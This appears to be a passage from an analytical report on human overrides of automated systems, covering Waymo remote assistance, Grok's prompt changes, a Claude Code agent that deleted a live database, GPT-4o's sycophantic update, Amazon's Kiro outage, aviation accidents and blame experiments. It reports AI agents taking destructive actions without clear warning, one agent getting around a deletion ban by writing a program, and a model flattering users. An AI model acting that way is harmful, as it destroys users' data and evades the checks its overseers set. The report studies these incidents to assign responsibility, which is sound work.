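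Waymo says that its staff give "advice, not control", and that the software makes every driving decision and may use or reject what an agent tells it. If so, the software decided to pass the school bus, and the agent only supplied a reason. Markey's office cites the incident as grounds for doubting the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

The doubt is justified, though Waymo promises less in its letter than it may appear to. Waymo says the car is designed to refuse *paths* that are unsafe in real-time conditions, and gives the example of a car that waits for a cyclist before following a suggested route. Cameras and other sensors can check a path for cyclists, but they cannot check in the same way whether an answer about a bus's legal status is true. If no child was in the road, software that was checking for collisions may have classified driving past as safe,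 even though it was illegal and dangerous in the way the law is meant to prevent.

Still, the car had some information of its own, since it had stopped and raised the possibility of active signals itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its sensors indicated a 90 per cent chance that the signals were on, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the signals would be on in 900, and agents would wrongly say "No" in 45 of them. The signals would be off in the other 100, and agents would correctly say "No" in 95. After a "No", the chance that the signals were on would therefore still be 45 in 140, or about 32 per cent, which is far too high for a car to proceed when it can simply wait.

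If the car had been only 50 per cent sure at first, the same "No" would have lowered the chance to 5 per cent, and relying on the agent would look much more reasonable. The NTSB has not published how confident the car was. That figure matters more to the attribution than almost anything else about the incident, because it would show whether the car lacked information or had the right answer and changed it because of the agent's reply.

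Waymo could accept a "Yes" from one agent and require a second opinion before acting on a "No". A wrong "No" sends the car past children who may be about to cross, while a wrong "Yes" only leaves it waiting behind the bus a little too long. Checking a "No" doesn't defeat the purpose of asking for help, because the car doesn't need an answer to stay safe.

A car cannot share legal or moral responsibility. Waymo's engineers chose how much weight it gives to an agent's answer, so its power to reject advice increases the designer's share of responsibility without removing the agent's. If the agent had said "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was, and if the software had required better evidence, the wrong answer would have had no effect, so the counterfactual test counts both the answer and the design as causes. On the evidence so far, the design deserves more attention, because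 an occasional wrong answer is certain in a service that provides 400,000 rides a week.

Markey also asks in his report whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered stale images. Neither problem seems a likely explanation here. Waymo's agents without American licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Neither delay would matter much when the bus stood still with its arms out while several vehicles went by. Both concerns are more relevant to remote driving.

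### The fault Waymo had already recalled

Waymo cars had been passing school buses for months before this, apparently without any help from an agent. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 over a case in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo that stopped at the side of a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side, close to children who were getting off. The Austin school district had reported 19 other incidents by December.

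*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo telling the regulator that its software was designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. Waymo updated the software by 17 November and then formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT for *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

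The Austin incident came eight weeks after that update. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, so being better than human drivers is not a very high standard. The incident does not show that the update failed, because the same violation can have a different cause. The car had stopped and sent a query to the agent, and it moved just after the agent answered.

But Waymo may not have fully repaired the software either. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

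The number of those later cars that had asked an agent first is not public. The NTSB mentions another incident in Austin on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but does not say whether the car sent a question. If agents' answers led to most of the later cases, Waymo would need to change the questions and how its cars treat the replies. If the cars were still moving out of the bus's way without an agent's input, the agent in Novi would be a small part of a larger software problem. The NTSB had not announced a probable cause by late autumn 2026.

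## Language models and AI agents: corrections that made things worse

People who correct a chatbot or a software agent usually change the instructions or files it works from, so a mistake can affect every answer or command that follows, whereas a remote operator who misjudges a gap damages one robotaxi. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok after complaints about its answers, and within two days Grok was praising Hitler. In February 2026 a programmer interrupted a coding agent that was creating unwanted equipment, gave it an old file, and lost his live database. The evidence that the correction made things worse is much stronger in the programmer's case than in Grok's.

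### Grok's new instructions

Grok replies to users who tag it in posts on X, Musk's social network. Its replies depend on a language model that xAI has already trained and on a *system prompt*, written instructions that the model receives with each question. Ordinary code assembles the prompt and adds the posts Grok is answering. Changing the prompt is much quicker and cheaper than retraining the model.

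In June 2025 a user objected to Grok's answer that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political* reports that several studies support that answer. Musk nevertheless accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". It is doubtful that Grok had a fault to correct, because Musk and his critics disagreed about what it should do.

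| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July, 7:01 p.m. | xAI adds lines to Grok's published system prompt |
| 8 July, about 2 a.m. | A code update begins adding a second set of instructions, which xAI had stopped using |
| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic remarks, praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler" |
| 8 July, about 6:15 p.m. | xAI switches off Grok's replies on X |
| 8 July, late | The company removes the new lines from the published prompt |

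The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* quotes xAI's 6 July instructions to Grok. Grok was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and "not shy away from ...", as long as the claims were well substantiated.

xAI blamed the second set of instructions. Its statement, part of which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, singled out three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to understand the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the answer engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech. They were active for 16 hours, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports. If xAI is right, old instructions came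 back into use by accident, much as an abandoned feature did at Knight Capital.

### How far the model was to blame

xAI blamed the instructions and the code that added them, and said the cause was independent of the underlying model. It also said the update had affected no other service built on its models. To find the responsible lines, its engineers ran *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. This is the counterfactual test in practice, and it is far easier with a chatbot than with an airliner, because engineers can submit the same post again with one line missing. But xAI described these experiments without giving their results.

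Even if the experiments were sound, they would show only that this model behaved badly with those lines and better without them. A differently trained model might have refused to praise Hitler even with the same lines. The three lines do not mention Jews or Hitler, so the content must have come from Grok's training or from the posts it was reading. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, points out that xAI trained Grok partly on X posts, where misinformation and conspiracy theories can be rampant. The instructions may explain why the behaviour began that night, but the model probably contributed too.

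Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The historian Angus Johnston called such explanations "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. An instruction to match a user's tone does not explain those references well, though the line about causing offence might.

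### Where the causal link is inferred

The complaints very likely led to the changes of 6 July. Musk had objected to Grok's reliance on the media and promised a fix, and the new lines were instructions to distrust the media. It is much less certain that those lines caused the antisemitic posts. Mahadevan and other observers inferred the connection from the timing and from how strongly chatbots react to small changes in their instructions. xAI's explanation of the posts does not mention the lines of 6 July.

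The posts Czopek quotes came after both changes, so their timing doesn't show which one caused them. The published lines were in force for about 31 hours before the code update. Similar posts from those hours would be strong evidence against xAI's account.

The Decoder describes a more useful experiment by The New York Times, whose reporters gave Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July prompt, it named the left. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The experiment shows that the prompts changed Grok's political answers, but the reporters did not test whether the 6 July prompt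 lines could produce praise for Hitler.

On 15 July xAI restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. If no similar outburst followed, that would be only weak evidence that the line was not enough to cause one by itself, because xAI had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. Most plausibly, the old instructions triggered the posts and the new ones may have made them more likely. If the old instructions were enough on their own, the incident was a botched software update that happened to follow a correction.

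A February 2025 incident is a clearer example of a correction that made things worse, though it did less harm. Users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had made the change "because they thought it would help", and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out. He added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture, but that does not explain why one employee could change a public chatbot's instructions.

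In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. xAI did not blame an individual for the July problem. A review of the published prompt might not have caught that problem, because the code added its instructions separately.

The July posts also caused trouble after xAI had deleted the instructions. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" posts. Willison records that xAI changed the prompt again to deal with this.

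### The lost database at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. In late February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. About an hour after he started, the agent deleted the live system behind his courses, including two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev soon published a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and *Hey Claude, where's my database?* is Rootly's later interview with him.

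The accident involved Terraform, a program that sets up and removes cloud equipment such as databases and networks. It records what it manages in a *state file*. Its "apply" command creates anything in the written plan that is missing from the state file, while "destroy" removes everything listed in the state file. Either command can do the wrong thing while working as designed if Terraform has the wrong state file.

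Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated his existing system as though it did not exist and began building it again. He had expected five or six new items and saw about a hundred.

| Step | Who decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform | Grigorev, against the agent's advice, to save $5 to $10 a month | One command could now reach both |
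| Run "apply" without the old state file | Grigorev left this to the agent | Terraform began creating duplicates |
| Interrupt the agent | Grigorev | Some duplicates remained, but the live system was intact |
| Delete only the duplicates | Grigorev gave the order, and the agent picked the items | The clean-up began safely |
| Supply an archive containing the old state file | Grigorev, so that the agent could compare old and new equipment | The agent now had a record of the live system |
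| Unpack the archive over the current state file | The agent, unnoticed by Grigorev | Terraform now listed the live system as its own |
| Run "destroy" | The agent proposed it, and Grigorev let it go ahead | The live system was gone |

The interruption was the right decision. The fault was still minor in this report's sense, because the duplicates might have added a little to the bill and removing them could have waited until morning. The damage came from how Grigorev and the agent cleaned up.

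Restoring the old state file was the proper remedy for the original fault, since Terraform would then have had a record of the live system. Running "destroy" with the new state file should have removed only the duplicates that Terraform had just created. But once the old file was in place, the same command applied to the live system. If the agent had finished the clean-up before Grigorev supplied the archive, he would probably have lost nothing.

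Fortune (2026) calls the setup mistake on the new laptop the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion, because an empty state file could not have pointed Terraform at the live database. Grigorev should have been more careful when he changed computers, but the more useful lesson is to check which equipment a state file lists before deleting anything.

AWS had deleted the automatic backups along with the database, and Grigorev had not known it would do this. Its support staff found a copy that he could not see in his account and used it to restore the database about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. While he waited, he had to consider that the data might be gone for good. In the end he had a day's outage and a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his cloud bill.

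### Whom Grigorev blames

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev writes. He had let the agent run commands he should have checked, relied on backups he had never fully tested, and left the database too easy to delete. In the interview he says he does not blame Claude.

The case for holding Grigorev responsible is fairly strong. He teaches Terraform, so he knew what "destroy" does. According to the interview, he had set the agent to act without asking permission and had rejected its advice to keep the two projects separate. He also saw that it was going to run "destroy". In his original post he writes that he didn't stop the command, while in the interview he recalls thinking it made sense and wanting to "nuke it". In either version he had a chance to prevent the loss by refusing the command. Because he had that chance and had set the agent's permissions himself, this is not much like Elish's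 moral crumple zone.

His account still gives the agent a larger causal role than "my fault" suggests. He had supplied the archive for comparison, and the agent replaced the current state file with it. The agent then proposed deleting everything listed in that file without warning him that this now included the live system. Grigorev says that, doing the work by hand, he would not have unpacked the live state file into the working folder and then run "destroy". He also recalls telling the agent to leave the live system alone and show him a list before deleting anything. If he did, the agent failed to follow the instruction. His original post mentions telling it to separate the duplicates from the live system, but not asking for a list.

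Without a full log of the session, the account of what he asked for and what the agent told him depends on his memory and on what he noticed at the time. His admissions are credible because he had little reason to exaggerate his own mistakes. His account of the agent's actions is less reliable because he missed the most important one while it was happening.

The companies that built the tools share some of the responsibility. Anthropic made an agent that could replace a critical file without making the consequences clear, and AWS made a database whose backups were deleted along with it. Grigorev is still responsible too, since he could have kept separate backups and required the agent to ask first. He now keeps separate backups and runs the commands himself. He says blocking particular commands isn't enough, citing a post he saw about another agent that got around a ban on a deletion command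 by writing a program to do the same thing. He thinks an agent should have no access to the live system, although he accepts some of that risk because he works alone.

### GPT-4o: a rollback that helped

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. Late that night its staff changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

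This time the old version was a sound choice because it had been working for ChatGPT's users a few days earlier. Unlike in the Knight case, nothing suggests that users' questions or the surrounding software had since changed in a way it couldn't handle. OpenAI also took a full day to make the change, to avoid causing new problems. The evidence that the change worked is OpenAI's own description of more balanced answers, since neither of its two posts about the incident includes a measurement.

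Training programs score a model's answers and make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings may have rewarded flattery. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained more briefly that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

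OpenAI also blamed its decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. Its other test results looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version, so the company released it. OpenAI later admitted that this "was the wrong call".

OpenAI therefore blamed its training, its tests and its own judgement, while xAI did not blame its model. The incidents were different, and both companies could be right. But in its account, xAI did not explain how the old instructions passed its checks, whereas OpenAI described the warning it had and why it released the update anyway. That makes OpenAI's account more useful to another company trying to avoid the same mistake, although both companies were investigating themselves.

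### Amazon's Kiro: a dispute without an override

In mid-December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending failed in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

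Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. The company had told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

In both accounts, nobody overrode Kiro. A senior employee complained that engineers had let an agent deal with a problem "without intervention". As in the Uber crash in Tempe, the question is why nobody stopped the system. The case is useful here mainly because it shows how a company can describe an agent's action as its user's mistake.

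The two accounts can be reconciled. Kiro was able to delete the environment because its permissions were too broad, and it chose to do so. Narrower permissions or a different choice would probably have prevented the outage, so both count as causes under the counterfactual test. Amazon's comparison with other tools is fair on permissions, because a person with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but it does not explain why the agent chose such a drastic remedy.

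"User error" is also an odd name for the permissions problem. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. If so, the failure was largely Amazon's, because as deployer it was responsible for access and approval. Amazon later required a colleague's review for access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says this is hard to reconcile with blaming the user. The new rule is weak evidence against Amazon's claim that AI was not the cause, because a second reviewer would also catch human mistakes. It is better evidence that the company's controls had been inadequate.

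Both sides' evidence has limits. The newspaper relied on anonymous employees, some of whom were sceptical of the tools, while Amazon sells Kiro and has a commercial reason to protect the product's reputation. They also disagreed about a second incident, which three employees linked to an older Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute was about where it took place.

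### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after what Fortune (2026) describes as four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in a single week. One kept customers from checking out for six hours. A briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" when describing a longer trend of incidents. It listed among the contributing factors new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

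Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use such tools. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error and its own systems, which had let the error spread further than it should have.

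Amazon's own description makes that hard to accept. If the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, the advice was a cause, even though the wiki was out of date and the engineer should have checked. This reverses the Austin case, in which a Waymo car acted on a person's wrong answer. Amazon has not said whether the engineer was trying to fix an existing fault, so the incident cannot be counted as an override that made a fault worse.

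## What the cases share, and how often overrides help

The table compares the incidents in which a person overrode a machine. It leaves out the Uber crash in Tempe and Amazon's Kiro outage, where nobody intervened. A dagger (†) marks an entry based on inference rather than on a record or an official finding. A dash means that no official finding or legal outcome is listed.

| Case | Fault | Likely harm if left alone | Override | What the operator could see | Time available | Safe state? | Official attribution | Legal outcome |
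|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Relief valve stuck open | Little, with emergency cooling left on | Crew cut the cooling | High water level; light suggesting a closed valve | About 100 minutes before serious overheating | Yes, with cooling on† | Operator action the major factor, explained by training, design and regulation | Utility and manufacturer settled; claim against government failed |
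| Air France 447, 2009 | Iced speed sensors | Little, if the crew held nose angle and thrust† | Co-pilot raised the nose | Conflicting speeds; stall warning that later stopped | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning | No | Six unranked events, five about the crew | Both companies acquitted, then convicted; further appeals |
| AirAsia 8501, 2014 | Cracked solder in rudder limiter | Repeated chimes | Crew cut power to two computers† | Recurring warning with reset instructions | Rest of the flight† | No, but the flight could continue | Five unranked factors: solder, maintenance, crew | – |
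| TransAsia 235, 2015 | False signal feathered right propeller | Little, if the crew steadied the aircraft | Captain shut down left engine | Enough to apply the standard procedure† | A few minutes† | On the runway only | Crew first; airline and regulator contributory | – |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Miscalibrated sensor triggered MCAS | Loss of the aircraft† | Captain trimmed against it, then handed over | Stick shaker, conflicting speeds, repeated trimming | Over 5 minutes | No | Nine unranked factors, five about design | Boeing prosecution dismissed; its former chief technical pilot acquitted |
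| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | Failed sensor triggered MCAS | Loss of the aircraft† | Crew cut out the trim motor, then restored it | Similar alarms; heavy control column | Under 4 minutes from first activation | No | MCAS alone; NTSB and BEA added the crew | Same as Lion Air 610 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one of eight servers | Growing losses† | Staff removed new code from the other seven | Unexplained trades; late, inaccurate figures | None without further loss | Yes, by disconnecting the router† | Firm's inadequate controls | $12 million penalty for the firm |
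| Key Largo, 2019 | No braking at a junction (disputed) | Probably a slower crash† | Driver pressed the accelerator | A dashboard message, but he was looking down | About 11 seconds | Yes, by stopping† | – | Driver 67 per cent, Tesla 33; appeal pending |
| Tesla robotaxis, 2025–26 | Car stopped or could not continue, in most cases | Delay† | Remote operator drove it | Camera images | Usually no deadline† | Usually yes | – | – |
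| Waymo in Austin, 2026 | None: the car stopped and asked | Delay in one lane† | Agent wrongly answered "No" | Camera images† | Until the bus left† | Yes | No probable cause yet | – |
| Grok, 2025 | Disputed answers | More complaints† | xAI changed the instructions | Users' complaints; Grok's answers | No deadline† | Yes, by switching off replies | None; xAI blamed old instructions | – |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Missing state file led to duplicates | A slightly higher bill† | Owner supplied the old file and let a deletion run | Unexpected items, but not the replaced file | Until morning or longer† | Yes† | None; the owner blamed himself | – |

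The column on likely harm has the most daggers because nobody can rerun these events without the override. Whether an override made things worse depends on how much harm would have happened without it. If the Tesla would have driven into the junction anyway, the override did not add most of the harm at Key Largo.

### How the harm grew

TransAsia 235 is the clearest example of a wrong diagnosis. The captain shut down the wrong engine, and that mistake caused nearly all the harm.

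Knight's staff also misjudged the cause. A wrong guess does little damage if the remedy is harmless, but theirs removed the new code that had been protecting seven servers. The AirAsia 8501 accident began in much the same way if someone in the cockpit cut the power to the two computers, but that step alone did not cause the crash.

At Three Mile Island, neither the valve light nor the level gauge showed operators the leak. Tesla's remote operators may have had a milder version of this problem when they judged small gaps from camera images.

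Air France 447 is the closest match for a takeover without practice, but only a partial one. The co-pilot had recently practised responding to a loss of airspeed readings, but not to a stall.

Ethiopian 302 and DataTalks.Club fit none of these descriptions well, because people took sensible actions in the wrong order. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches but used them before trimming the nose back up. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev supplied the right file before the agent had finished deleting the duplicates. A procedure that lists the correct steps can fail this way unless it also gives what must be true before each one. After the first MAX crash, for example, the FAA told pilots that they could trim before using the switches, but not that they had to.

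The other cases that fit poorly are Key Largo, where the driver had noticed no fault, and Grok, where it is unclear whether the correction caused the outburst. The Waymo agent's "No" was wrong, but nobody has established whether the agent misread the bus or the question. The categories also overlap, and anyone sorting the cases already knows how each one ended, so the number of cases in each category would mean little.

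### Whether the machine could wait

A stopped robotaxi can usually wait. Leaving it there causes a delay, but moving it carries a risk, so its remote operator should have a good reason to take over, such as the car having stopped on a railway crossing. A pilot whose autopilot has disconnected has to take over, because somebody must fly the aircraft. The best they can do is disturb its flight as little as possible while they work out what is wrong.

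Even when operators cannot stop a system, they can sometimes leave a fault alone. The crew of AirAsia 8501 could not stop in mid-air, but they could have tolerated the chimes until they landed in Singapore. Knight, by contrast, could have disconnected its router, and it needed to do so immediately because it was losing an average of about $10 million a minute.

People also have to know that waiting is safe. The crew at Three Mile Island did not know this, because their training made leaving the pumps on seem reckless.

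### The overrides that nobody investigates

Almost every case in the table came to public attention because something went wrong. Among the overrides that helped, OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is well known because the faulty version had already annoyed users, and the Lion Air crew's safe landing in Jakarta is well known because the same aircraft crashed the next morning. If an engineer had replaced the sensor overnight, the only record of that crew's work might have been a maintenance entry that did not mention the stick shaker.

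The success rate of overrides cannot be calculated from accident files, because they leave out the attempts that went well. Tesla's crash reports have the same gap for remote takeovers.

Software companies have a similar gap in their records. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that the VOID, a public collection of software incident reports, contains few "near misses", which it defines as incidents that had no noticeable effect on customers but still required the organisation to intervene. That definition covers many successful overrides. Near misses are harder to detect, they often do not trigger a company's formal incident process, and publishing them can hurt the company's reputation. Records of AI incidents have the same weakness. MIT warns that its charts of AI incidents are subject to sampling bias because they rely on voluntary reports.

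### Pilots on ordinary flights

The FAA's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) comes closer to supplying the missing cases. (CAST here is an aviation safety team, not Leveson's method.) The working group combined accident and incident reports with interviews and observations of ordinary flights, which auditors choose at random from an airline's operations.

Equipment malfunctions posed a threat on 20 per cent of those ordinary flights, and nearly all flights with a malfunction land without harm. The group also reviewed major incidents, which it treats as cases where pilots successfully contained the risk, and found that malfunctions figured in more than half of them. In some of these incidents, the designers had not foreseen the failure and the pilots had no checklist for it.

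This is strong evidence that pilots routinely cope with faults, but weaker evidence about overrides. The 20 per cent includes pilots who left the automation running as well as those who switched something off, and nobody knows what would have happened if the pilots had done nothing.

Malfunctions were a factor in 15 per cent of the accidents. This is lower than the figure for observed flights, probably because observers note any malfunction that complicates a flight, while accident investigators list only those they think contributed to the crash.

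More than 60 per cent of the accident reports identified an error in manual handling, which supports Bainbridge's worry about unpractised skills. But in roughly a quarter of the accidents, pilots were overconfident in the automation, and some were reluctant to intervene. If an airline responded to the AirAsia crash by telling pilots to leave the automation alone, it could make accidents like these more likely.

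Even a sound decision to intervene can be carried out poorly. When pilots abandoned an unstable landing approach and climbed away, they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, 98 per cent of the time. They abandoned only 3 per cent of unstable approaches, so most pilots probably had little practice at climbing away. Almost every group the FAA's team interviewed was worried about declining handling skills, though few could offer direct evidence.

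### Software engineers and users of coding agents

Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched the VOID's collection, by then more than 10,000 reports, for terms such as "automation", "load balancer" and "alerting". The search found 459 reports, and 189 remained in the final set. People had to intervene to resolve 75 per cent of these incidents, or about 142.

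That figure shows that engineers cannot simply leave automation to repair itself, but it does not show that their first intervention helped. Knight's failure could count among the 75 per cent even though its staff initially spread the fault. The sample probably also exaggerates how often people are needed, because a system that fixes itself before customers notice seldom leads to a public report.

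Coding-agent software can record human interventions, including those that cause no trouble. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's 2026 study of millions of interactions, found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. A turn is the agent's work in response to one message. If interruptions were independent, a new user would have a 64 per cent chance of interrupting at least once in 20 turns, and an experienced user an 85 per cent chance. Stopping an agent is therefore routine, and a disaster like Grigorev's is one outcome among a very large number of interruptions.

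Experienced users interrupt the agent nearly twice as often as new users, though the difference is only four percentage points, which The Decoder describes as small. They also let the agent act without any approval in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. This is probably because experienced users stop checking each action in advance and watch for trouble instead. The agent also stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, so some of the pauses that protect users come from the software.

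These counts do not measure whether the interruptions helped. Grigorev's interruption was sound, but he still lost his database for a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission and suggests that approval can become a habit. Anthropic was defending a change that removes many of those requests, so it had a reason to favour that interpretation. Most requests may be harmless, and a 97 per cent approval rate would be worrying only if a substantial share of the approved actions were dangerous.

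### Experiments that compare people and machines

Experiments can measure how well the machine would have done alone, which field records leave out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.23.

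In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the experiments tested how well people choose between that output and their own judgement. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

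One study ran three tests, two of which are shown here, using the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, an operator's skill at the specific decision matters more than a general policy for or against overrides. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

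None of this evidence gives a success rate for overrides in emergencies. The experiments mostly concern advice, whereas a pilot or remote driver has to take control of moving equipment. They also measure average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth including a person who lowers average accuracy but prevents rare, severe errors. That is much of the reason for having pilots.

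*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss did not appear when Vaccaro's team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which focuses on generative AI and covers newer, almost entirely different studies, again found that people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. More capable AI does not seem to have removed the problem.

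People may also override a machine for reasons unrelated to whether they know better. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise an answer when an AI they knew to be 85 per cent accurate disagreed with them. Concern about how they would look to others made them follow the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Each additional override reduced the number of correct answers by about 0.6 on average (2.7 divided by 4.5), which implies that the participants' own answers were right only about 25 per cent of the time in those cases. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes the AI was as accurate on the disputed answers as on the rest.

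Courts offer a useful comparison because they can record both the algorithm's recommendation and the judge's decision, whether or not the two agree. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on such decisions, reports frequent overrides. In one experiment, judges followed a risk-scoring tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they were better at picking out relevant information it did not have. Even with complete records, researchers cannot observe what a defendant held in jail would have done if released.

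## Whom people blame: experiments

A judge who rejects an algorithm's recommendation or an operator who overrides a machine may be held responsible if harm follows. To study how people assign that blame, psychologists show them vignettes, which are short accounts of an accident, and vary one detail at a time. Most of the vignettes concern cars or doctors.

### Two drivers in one car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six co-authors, 2020) describes stories about cars with two drivers. The primary driver drives, while the secondary driver watches and steps in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In every story, the primary driver stays in lane and a pedestrian dies.

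In a *bad intervention*, staying in lane is safe, but the secondary driver swerves and kills someone in the next lane. In a *missed intervention*, a pedestrian is straight ahead and the secondary driver fails to swerve, so both drivers have made a mistake.

For the first study, the researchers recruited 786 American participants online. Each participant read about one type of car and rated, on 100-point scales, how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives these averages of the two ratings.

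| Who drives and who supervises | What happens | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human supervises | Human swerves into the pedestrian | 87 | 16 |
| Human drives, machine supervises | Machine swerves into the pedestrian | 19 | 84 |
| Machine drives, human supervises | Neither avoids the pedestrian | 73 | 57 |
| Human drives, machine supervises | Neither avoids the pedestrian | 78 | 53 |

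After a bad intervention, participants blamed whichever driver had swerved, about equally whether it was a human or a machine. After a missed intervention, they blamed the human more than the machine in both roles, by about 17 points overall.

Most of that gap arises because people blame the machine less when it shares the car with a human. In a car with two machine drivers, each received a blame score of about 68 for a missed intervention. A machine that made the same mistake alongside a human scored 11 to 15 points lower. Humans scored about 74 in a car with two human drivers, and 73 to 78 when they shared it with a machine. This only partly fits Elish's moral crumple zone, because the machine's blame fell by more than the human's rose.

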